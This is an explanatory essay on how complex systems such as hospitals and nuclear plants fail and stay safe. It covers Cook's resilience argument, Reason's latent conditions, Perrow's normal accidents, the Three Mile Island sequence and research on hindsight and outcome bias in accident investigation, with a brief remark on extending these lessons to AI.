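# How everyday adaptation produces safety in complex systems, and what this means for AI

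## What does it mean to say that people make complex systems safe?

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that began by asking why hospitals, aircraft and power plants have few disasters even though they contain plenty of faults on any ordinary day. Its researchers argue that the people who do the work keep adjusting it to conditions nobody planned for, and so stop most faults before they hurt anyone. The best-known statement of the idea is in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), where the physician Richard Cook wrote that "people continuously create safety". Opponents, many of them engineers, hold that designers have to build safety in and that staff who improvise can also undo it.

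An invented example of an ordinary night on a hospital ward shows what Cook meant. The ward is one nurse short, the pharmacy delivery is late, and an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, keeps sounding its alarm. The nurse in charge moves the two sickest patients next to the desk, where she can see them, and lets the paperwork wait. Someone borrows antibiotics from the ward upstairs. Another nurse fetches a replacement pump, notices that it is still set to the last patient's rate, which is ten times too fast for this one, and corrects the rate before starting the pump. In the morning every patient is fine, and nobody files a report because people outside the ward see no sign of a problem.

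Safety researchers would call the ward a *sociotechnical system*, meaning people, machines, rules and organisations that produce a result together. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions turn bad. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the resilience school's most persistent critic, uses nearly the same definition in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), and gives a runaway chemical reaction as an example. The second pump was a hazard from the moment it reached the bedside, because it still had the old rate in it. Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* defines an *accident* as "an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss". The nurse who reset the pump had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused a loss but did not. A *defence* is anything that people put in place to stop a hazard from becoming a loss, whether it is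 a device, a rule, a check or a person. The alarm is a defence, and so is the habit of reading the display before pressing start.

Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, place nurses, physicians, technicians and pharmacists at the *sharp end*, where people work directly with the hazard. They place regulators, administrators, economic policy makers and technology suppliers at the *blunt end*, where people control the resources and constraints of everyone at the sharp end. Whoever approved a roster with no spare nurse was working at the blunt end, probably some weeks before the shift.

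### Safety and reliability

Leveson has argued for decades that a system like the ward can be unsafe even when every part of it does its job. The argument depends on the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and a system can be safe without being reliable or reliable without being safe.

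Her standard case is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced spurious sensor signals. Engineers knew that the legs did this, and they had also told the software team that such signals would mean the craft had landed. So the software shut off the descent engines, as its specification required, and the lander fell to the surface and broke up. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact, and improving either part's quality would not have saved the mission. *Engineering a Safer World* calls this a component interaction accident, rather than a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

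So nobody can certify a part as safe on its own. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, causing an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

The same distinction applies to people, which is where it matters most for Cook's idea. A nurse who departs from a procedure is unreliable by the engineering definition. Her departure can cause an accident, but it can also prevent one when the procedure doesn't fit the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators followed their training and made things worse. Full compliance is rare in any case. Rasmussen (1997) points out in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that civil servants can strike by following the rules exactly.

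None of this shows that departures from procedure do more good than harm. Leveson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The first officer was also adjusting to conditions. To keep to the schedule, he had gone back to the wheelhouse before anyone shut the doors, as officers on that ship commonly did. Everyone involved, from the harbour designers to the captain, made sensible decisions given what they knew, but those decisions combined to cause the accident. Leveson concludes that someone has to control safety at the level of the whole system.

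### Cook's argument

*How Complex Systems Fail* is a short note with eighteen numbered points and almost no data. Cook never published it in a journal, but people share it in fields from aviation to software incident response. The points read better as one argument than as the collection of maxims that the numbering suggests.

The argument starts from work that is dangerous by nature. A hospital can change how often it gives patients strong drugs, but a drug that could not hurt anyone would probably not do much good. Because the possible losses are so bad, people add more and more defences over the years, such as backup equipment, training, certification and work rules.

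Defences change which faults matter. Suppose three defences each miss one fault in a hundred. If they miss independently, all three will miss the same fault one time in a million. That is a big assumption, because pressure to cut costs, which Rasmussen thought caused major accidents, can weaken every defence at once. The accidents that still happen mostly result from several small faults occurring together, and would not happen if any one were missing. Three Mile Island is the classic example. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the four produced readings that were correct but misleading, and over half of the reactor core melted.

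If a single fault does so little damage, nobody has much reason to find and fix it. Removing every fault would cost too much, and before an accident it is hard to tell which ones would have mattered. So faults stay in the system as what Cook calls latent failures. The mix of faults keeps changing as equipment, staff and procedures change, even when people make those changes to remove faults. Every complex system therefore always runs with some faults in it.

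The system does run, and Cook credits this partly to redundancy and partly to people. Practitioners have to both get the work done and prevent accidents, and the two jobs conflict. *A brief look at the New Look in complex system failure* (Cook, 1999) gives the example of an anaesthetist trying to protect a patient's heart. Low blood pressure reduces the heart muscle's work, but high blood pressure keeps it supplied with oxygen. The hospital also wants lower costs and a faster turnover of patients, and the anaesthetist needs to stay on good terms with the surgeon. No policy settles how to balance these demands, so the anaesthetist settles it through their actions.

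Cook calls such adjustments adaptations. Staff usually pick a well-rehearsed response and only occasionally invent a new one. The nurse who put her sickest patients by the desk was using an adaptation Cook lists, concentrating scarce resources where she expected the most demand.

The remaining points mostly follow from these. If an accident needs several faults, an investigator who names one "root cause" is choosing among them. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome foreseeable once one knows it, makes the investigator more likely to blame whoever acted last. The usual remedies, such as a new rule or device, add parts to the system where new faults can occur. Operators who have never been near a failure will not recognise when they are approaching one.

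### What could prove it wrong

Several of Cook's points can help an investigator decide where to look, but they are not findings, because no evidence could show them to be false. "Catastrophe is always just around the corner" is consistent with any number of years without a catastrophe. "All practitioner actions are gambles" is true by definition, because Cook uses "gamble" to mean an act with an uncertain outcome. Cook, like Leveson, also chooses to define safety as a property of systems and not of components. Even the opening claim, that complex systems are intrinsically hazardous, largely reflects which systems Cook chose to discuss. Perrow counts universities as complex systems, although a failure such as a dean's absence doesn't kill anyone.

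The claim that catastrophe takes multiple failures is harder to assess. Perrow says that when a dam gives way, a component has simply failed. Cook could answer that a dam is not complex in the relevant sense, but then the claim is nearly true by definition. The Mars Polar Lander is also a problem for the claim, because no component failed at all. Counting a gap in the requirements as a failure would rescue the claim, but under so broad a definition an investigator could find several failures behind any accident. A fair test would fix in advance what counts as a failure, and would also look for the same failures in places that had no accident. Perrow complains that nobody does the second part. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an explosion blame them without visiting the plants that had both and did not explode.

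Researchers can check the claim that people stop most faults from becoming accidents by watching normal work and counting the faults people stop. But chance stops many faults too. After a gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a disaster like Bhopal, because the other conditions were absent. Perrow's list of those conditions is mainly wind, sparks and how many people live nearby; only the warning and the plant's emergency response depend on what people do. When the Flixborough chemical plant in England blew up in 1974, few workers were there because it was a Saturday. A long run without disasters is therefore weak evidence that staff are creating safety. To show that they are, researchers have to observe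 them doing it or see what happens when they no longer can.

Safety also varies between industries. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), who work within the school, write in *Resilience Engineering* that healthcare still has high rates of adverse events, while Perrow calls commercial flying safer than being at home. Skilled people adapt in both industries, so adaptation alone seems unlikely to account for the difference.

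Some of Cook's other points are straightforward predictions. He expects remedies after an accident to do little to prevent the next one, and operators with experience of failure to perform better than those without it. A before-and-after comparison could test the first prediction, and a training trial could test the second.

### Where the idea came from

Cook drew on about twenty years of work by others. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Perrow (1999) argued in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, that some systems are so intricate and tightly connected that occasional accidents are inevitable. In 1987 Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, a group from Berkeley, reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that they had expected aircraft carrier crews to follow procedures strictly but found them surprisingly flexible. The psychologist James Reason supplied the field's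 most familiar picture, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes: defences are slices of cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, treated safety as a problem of control that runs from government down to the shop floor, with everyday practice creeping towards the limit of what is safe. Resilience engineering held its first symposium in 2004, and Woods and Hollnagel opened its founding book, in *Prologue*, by complaining that hindsight had always dominated safety work. In the 2010s Hollnagel proposed "Safety-II", which studies what goes right in daily work, as a contrast to "Safety-I", which only prevents what goes wrong. Leveson (2020) replied in *Safety III* that his Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

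Apart from its definitions, the idea that people make complex systems safe includes claims that evidence could support or undermine. One is that accidents in well-defended systems come from combinations of existing faults. Another is that the people who work directly with a system continuously create safety, and that without their adjustments more of those faults would end in harm.

The third is that this can guide the management of new technology, including AI. Cook warned that a technology that removes frequent small failures may make rare large ones possible, and that by the time one occurs, so much else may have changed that nobody can see the connection. Woods and Cook advise hospitals to ask how a new computer system will alter roles, judgments and coordination while changes are still easy to make. Leveson, who agrees with the resilience school on little, expects AI in process control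 to make it even harder for operators to supervise automation. But extending lessons from hospitals to AI requires a large inference, because Cook's practitioners are nearly always close to the danger in time and place, while someone who runs an AI service may be nowhere near the person it harms.

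## How do accidents arise from faults that were already there?

A fault can sit in a hospital or a power plant for years without hurting anyone and then help to cause a disaster. Cook's argument needs an explanation of how this happens, and James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) provides one. It distinguishes two ways people contribute to accidents. An *active failure* is an error or a broken rule with an immediate bad effect, and it usually comes from someone at the sharp end, such as a pilot or a signalman. A *latent failure* is an earlier decision or action whose harmful effects stay hidden until it combines with other events. Latent failures are most likely to come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

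Reason later used the term *latent conditions* instead. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the change to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who saw that a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. If the nurse on the hospital ward had started the replacement pump without reading its display, that would have been an active failure. The roster with no spare nurse was a latent condition, and it may have been a sensible use of the hospital's budget.

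Reason cited figures suggesting that latent failures matter more. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them and design deficiencies 33%. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8%. That figure seems to come from one subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems (16% of 52% is 8.3%). If so, it leaves out operators who lacked knowledge or misunderstood a colleague. Adding everything the institute filed under poor knowledge or training and under miscommunication brings the share to about 21%. That is still a minority, but the operators' share depends a lot on how someone sorts the causes.

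*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article in the British Medical Journal, introduced doctors to the Swiss cheese model. Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in the defences keep opening, closing and moving, so they line up only for a moment. Active failures open holes that usually close again soon. Latent conditions can create holes that last for years, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. They also make active failures more likely, for example by leaving people tired and hurried. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one but which keep coming until somebody drains the swamp, which stands for the latent conditions.

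### What the defences have in common

How much a shared weakness matters is easy to work out. Take four defences that each fail one time in ten, which is a poor record. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that for 1% of the time some shared condition weakens all four at once, so that each fails one time in two. During that 1%, all four fail together one time in 16. The overall rate is then

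0.01 × (1/2)⁴ + 0.99 × (1/10)⁴ = 0.000625 + 0.000099 = 0.000724,

or about 7 in 10,000. One bad night in a hundred makes a loss seven times as likely, and about 86% of the losses happen on the bad nights.

An inspector who checked each defence separately could easily miss this, because each would fail 10.4% of the time instead of 10%. Multiplying the four rates would give a combined failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, a sixth of the true figure.

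The obvious remedies also help less than expected. If the shared condition also weakens a fifth defence of the same quality, adding that defence lowers the rate only to about 3 in 10,000, instead of cutting it tenfold. Halving every defence's failure rate on ordinary nights barely lowers the overall rate, to about 6 in 10,000. Preventing the bad nights altogether brings it back to 1 in 10,000.

Staffing is the clearest example of a shared condition. On the ward, an alarm is useless unless a nurse is free to answer it, a second check on a drug needs a second nurse, and reading a pump's display takes time that a hurried nurse may not have. Taking one nurse off the roster weakens all three defences. A maintenance backlog can likewise weaken both alarms and backup pumps, and a budget cut can cause both the backlog and the staff shortage.

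Reason traces understaffing, bad schedules and poor maintenance to senior managers, who have to divide money, people and time between production and safety. He expects production to win most short-term conflicts, because spending on it gives quick and clear results. The result of spending on safety is mostly that accidents don't happen, and they might not have happened anyway.

A backup can also fail because the part it backs up has failed. The booster joints of the space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring seal behind the first. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. The backup also contributed to the shuttle's destruction by influencing the launch decision, since managers agreed to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted it.

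Leveson argues that Reason's model assumes defences are independent and leaves out the causes of their failure. The sociologist Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that defences often do depend on each other, but that this doesn't count against the model. He points to a fuller diagram in Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, in which a triangle under the defences represents the workplace and the organisation, with paths running up from both. The diagram also has a path for accidents that involve no unsafe act by the crew, such as the two shuttle disasters.

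Hopkins is right about the book, but most people know only the slices, which don't show that one decision can make holes in all of them. Even the simple picture confuses people. In a questionnaire described by Larouzee and Le Coze, only 30% of health professionals who said they were at ease with the model identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half misread the arrow.

### Three Mile Island

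The accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor began just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, but several of the faults involved already existed.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, water had leaked at least twice into the air lines that controlled some valves in the plant's feedwater system, and nobody had fixed the problem. Two days before the accident, staff had closed two valves on the emergency feedwater lines for a routine test, and they may never have reopened them. A relief valve above the reactor, or another valve near it, leaked slightly, so the drain pipe below always ran hot. The President's Commission on the accident found that the relief valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

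Much the same accident had nearly happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the instruments and interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences, because the plant was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

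On the day of the accident, the leak into the air lines probably set off the first failure, which stopped the main feedwater pumps. Those pumps feed the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Without that feedwater, the reactor's cooling water heated up, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened, as its designers intended. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Its fuel still gave off about 6% of its normal heat, which had to be removed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the two closed valves blocked their water. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

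The indicator light had gone out, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Water in the reactor had started to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer, the tank at the top of the cooling system. The operators saw the water level there rise while the pressure fell, a combination nobody in the room had met before, even in a simulator. They had been trained to judge the amount of water by that level, and to avoid filling the system completely because this makes the pressure hard to control. So when the emergency injection pumps came on at 1,000 gallons a minute, an operator cut the flow to under 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had left the injection alone, the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open.

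Another clue was the temperature of the drain pipe, which reached 285°F. One of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, but the pipe had been close to 200°F for so long that the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. The crew's adaptation to a small fault hid a large one. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the crew had no way to pick out the important ones, and the printer that logged them ran more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. At 6:22 someone closed the backup valve, but the crew took almost another hour to turn the injection back up.

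Most of this fits Reason's account very well, except for the closed emergency valves. Reason describes each factor behind such accidents as necessary but not sufficient on its own. The valves were one of the most obvious latent conditions at Three Mile Island, yet they were apparently not necessary for the accident. The crew found and opened them after eight minutes, and investigators judged that the delay distracted people but had no significant effect on the outcome.

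### Finding latent conditions afterwards

If investigators can find a latent condition that made little difference to an accident, they can presumably find others at plants that had no accident. Reason himself held that every system has latent conditions. So Perrow's complaint that investigators never visit the plants that did not explode applies to latent conditions too.

In 1990 Reason called the terms of his own theory of latent failures "still unacceptably vague". He compared it to the discredited theory that some people are accident-prone by personality, and said that his would be discredited too if investigators could identify latent failures only by working back from a particular accident. To avoid that, researchers would have to find general indicators of a system's health and show that they correlate with accidents across many kinds of system.

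He did cite one comparison of roughly this sort, a 1983 study of safe and unsafe companies matched on other variables. The two groups differed most in how concerned top managers were with safety, and next most in the quality of their safety information systems. This is better evidence than a collection of accident reports because it includes safe companies. But the study measures how companies deal with safety information, and provides little evidence of how many latent conditions they had.

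Reason later worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place from the accident (1997, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze). In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young and colleagues (2004) went further, arguing that a dogmatic search for latent conditions had created an illusion that management is responsible for every error. They also argued that what people do at the sharp end sometimes matters more. Part of their complaint was that hindsight makes latent conditions much easier to find.

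In 2006 Reason and his co-authors conceded that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", and added that nobody had intended it as a scientific model on that level. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but an accident report full of latent conditions does not confirm the model, since investigators could have written one whatever had happened. The common-cause argument can be tested before an accident happens, by using records of when each defence failed to check whether the failures cluster on short-staffed nights.

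### Normal accidents

Reason thought that managers could find and fix latent conditions in advance. Perrow's normal accident theory, which drew on Three Mile Island, holds that this will never be enough in systems with two features. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that the parts depend on each other so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A system with both will sooner or later have an accident that its operators could neither foresee nor interrupt. Perrow calls such accidents normal because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

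On this view, extra defences may not help and may even do harm. A new safety device adds parts and connections, which makes the system harder to understand, and people who feel protected take more risks. Three Mile Island has several examples. The relief valve was there to protect the reactor from high pressure. The two emergency valves needed reopening only because staff had closed them to test the emergency pumps. Each of the 100 alarms must have seemed worth having when someone added it, but together they were useless. Reason agrees with Perrow, writing that defences in depth make a system hard for its operators to understand.

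People could probably have foreseen the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had each pointed out the problem more than a year before. A 1974 study of reactor risks also implied that people should have expected such an accident after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States. Perrow could answer that the people who run plants get many warnings and cannot know which will matter. That is generally true, but these warnings described the specific mistake the operators later made, and a letter to the other plants would have cost almost nothing.

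The theory is also difficult to test because its two variables are hard to measure. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart by his own judgement. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and gave manufacturing and mining low scores. Leveson and colleagues object that the accident records don't match these ratings. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and commercial flying is very safe, but mining has always been dangerous, and so are many refineries and chemical plants. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence for the theory. Engineers could instead rate individual designs without knowing their accident records, and then compare the ratings with the records.

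Leveson and colleagues' main objection is that complexity and coupling are choices. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections or leave more slack, all without adding another layer of defence. Their best example is air traffic control. The Berkeley researchers had cited it as a high reliability organisation, their term for a hazardous operation with very few accidents, and as proof that a tightly coupled system can be safe. Leveson and colleagues say it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and spaced aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

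Perrow's supporters can reasonably reply that slack costs money. Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. They also attribute the uniformity of American nuclear reactors to politics, not physics, but people near a plant still have to live with the resulting design. If budgets and politics keep pushing designers towards tight coupling, accidents may be normal in practice even though engineers know how to avoid them.

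Leveson and colleagues have some evidence that safety need not take so much time and money. In their model of NASA's programme for returning to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2% and made the design much less safe, while early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget. But this was a model of one programme, built by people who promote the approach to engineers, and we can't tell from it how often the same thing happens in chemical plants or hospitals.

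Sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation is less reassuring than it sounds, because there have been many near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected a long list of them, and Leveson and colleagues accept that it can be read as a record of either good defences or good luck.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow and Reason both start from things that fail, and Perrow includes failure in his definition of an accident. That leaves out accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

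A defence against one hazard can create another, as in an example from Leveson and colleagues. A pilot who sees danger on the runway should break off the landing and climb away. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can order this, and it is nearly always safe because there is so little traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, pilots who did the same thing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. This can happen even when the landing pilot is right to climb away, the other pilot has permission to take off, and both aircraft are working properly.

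The airport has to change its takeoff and landing procedures, or build its runways somewhere else. More careful pilots would not solve the problem, because neither pilot knows enough about what the other is doing. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, cases like this are a lack of control over the system as a whole. A supporter of Reason could call the runway layout a latent condition, and that seems fair. But multiplying the failure rates of the defences, as in the example of the four defences, would not give the risk of a collision, because the two aircraft can collide while every defence is working.

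## Why do accidents look avoidable afterwards?

After an accident, investigators know which faults mattered, but the people on shift at the time did not. Hindsight makes operators' mistakes look more obvious, and Young and colleagues complained that it also makes latent conditions easier to find. Psychologists have measured two separate effects. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias tends to make people rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

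Suppose 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation. If a reviewer learns that a patient died and then says the surgeon should have expected a 20% risk, that is hindsight bias. It is outcome bias if the reviewer accepts the 8% but thinks less of the surgeon for operating because the patient died. The two can combine, because the decision to operate looks more careless if the death seems to have been likely.

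### How large the effects are

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) reported the first experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave 367 students in Israel short passages about obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated how likely each of four outcomes was. Others made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence that said which outcome had happened. For most of them, that sentence was false.

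Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from students who weren't told the outcome and 38% from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. All 24 comparisons in the experiment went the same way, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome students read also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 if they thought the British had won, and at 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

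Some of this could be sensible, since someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. So Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, and the ones among the 94 who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Investigators do much the same thing when they judge what an operator should have foreseen.

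Later studies put the average effect at small to moderate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. These results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39, a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

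Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people, and FORRT's online record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists its effect size as 0.60. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Combining all its comparisons gave an effect size of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian one that both may come from the same data. Hindsight bias is probably real on average, but it doesn't show up clearly in every group.

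The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor recommended a bypass operation to relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The operation killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the doctor's reasoning from his death.

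Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. Only 44 participants said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success. Most people apparently think it is right to judge a decision partly by how it turned out, so telling them they do this may not change much.

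Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed under anaesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Making a temporary injury permanent cut the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28.

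Caplan and colleagues' results could come from either bias, because the reviewers may have thought the permanent injuries were easier to foresee. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately. In the study, 191 Dutch doctors read four cases, each with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. For three of the cases, the table gives the doctors' average estimate of how likely a bad outcome had been and the share who called the care adequate.

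| Case | Measure | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Care adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Trauma | Care adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain | Care adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 38% | 49% | 62% |

The ending made no difference in the fourth case, a headache that the doctors in the story had treated excellently. The chest pain case is the most interesting for safety because the researchers had chosen it as an example of poor care. A good ending tripled the share of doctors who judged that care acceptable. So knowing the outcome can make decent care look bad, but it can also hide bad care that happened not to hurt anyone, as in many near misses.

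### One alarm in a thousand

Suppose the monitors on a hospital ward sound 1,000 alarms in a fortnight, and 5 of them are real. If checking an alarm takes three minutes, answering every alarm immediately would take 50 hours, or ten hours for each real one. Nobody on a short-staffed ward has that time, so the nurses leave most alarms until they have finished what they are doing, and 995 times out of 1,000 the delay makes no difference. Then one night a nurse finishes measuring out a drug before answering an alarm that turns out to be real, and the patient dies.

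In Fischhoff's first experiment on hindsight bias, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. Doubling the odds of 5 to 995 gives a probability of about 1%, which would hardly make the nurse look negligent. This is only a rough guess, because Fischhoff's outcomes were all much more likely than that, and the effect was larger for the less likely ones. But it suggests that much of the problem is that the investigator looks only at the one alarm in the accident file, which was real, and not at the other 999.

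The investigator may also find a clue in how long the alarm lasted. Suppose it went on for more than 30 seconds, as did 4 of the 5 real alarms and 100 of the 995 false ones. Only 4 of those 104 long alarms were real, or just under 4%, but in an accident report the length looks like a sign the nurse missed. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, made the same point about the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that her book strongly influenced his first experiments. It describes how people blamed the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were "buried in noise".

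The nurse may still have been wrong. If a missed alarm can kill, a 1 in 200 chance that it is real may well justify taking three minutes to check, depending on what else she had to do. She couldn't have known that this alarm was real, but anyone with the alarm records could have worked out before the patient died that a ward that ignores 1,000 alarms will ignore about 5 real ones.

### How hindsight enters an investigation

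Accident reports are full of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as "She should have checked the monitor." Some are useful. The President's Commission concluded that the core at Three Mile Island would have survived if the crew had left the emergency injection alone. Engineers can learn from this which action mattered, but not why the crew cut the flow. The crew's training explains why, and an investigator who is satisfied with "they should have left it alone" may never examine that training.

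Fischhoff compares reasoning back from an outcome to solving a maze backwards. Someone who starts at the exit can easily miss the places where a person coming from the entrance would get lost. An investigator working back from an accident first reaches the last person who acted, who is usually the easiest to imagine behaving differently. The psychologist Neal Roese told the Kellogg School of Management (2012) that people who feel they knew an outcome all along don't stop to examine why it happened.

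*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) therefore treats an operator's error as a symptom, and as the starting point for investigating what produced it. If the hospital only retrains the nurse, her eventual replacement will hear the same 1,000 alarms.

Going further back does not lead to a root cause, though. The nurse ignored the alarm because she was busy, she was busy because the ward was one nurse short, and the ward was short because someone had cut the budget. The monitors gave so many false alarms because someone had set their limits too tightly. All of this can be true at once, so the investigator has to decide where to stop, and will probably stop at something the hospital can fix or someone it can blame. Woods and colleagues describe attributing error as "fundamentally a social and psychological process and not an objective, technical one".

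An investigation can establish facts, such as whether a nurse read a pump's display, and some places to stop looking for causes are better than others. Resetting the monitors would probably prevent more deaths than retraining one nurse, and the hospital can check this by counting alarms before and after. An investigation can reasonably choose the cause that is most worth removing, although "root cause" is a misleading name for it.

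### What investigators can do about it

Investigators can start by reconstructing the event as the people in it experienced it. They draw up a timeline from logs, recordings and interviews. For each point, they write down what the people involved could see and hear, what those people were trying to achieve, what else needed their attention, and what their experience would have led them to expect. The investigators wait until this is done to add what nobody knew at the time. The Three Mile Island crew's decision to cut the injection looks sensible on a timeline that leaves out the open valve, which the crew didn't know about.

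Records made at the time are better evidence of what people expected than their later memories. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. When they later asked them to recall their predictions, many overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An operator interviewed a month after an accident may be just as wrong about what they expected, and may blame themselves for the accident.

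The next step is to compare the accident with ordinary days. For the ward, that means counting how many alarms the nurses ignored, and for how long, on other nights with similar staffing. If everyone ignores alarms on most nights, the fact that the nurse ignored them can't by itself explain why this night was different. Perrow complained that this kind of comparison was missing. Plaum and colleagues make the related suggestion that hospitals should review cases whatever their outcome.

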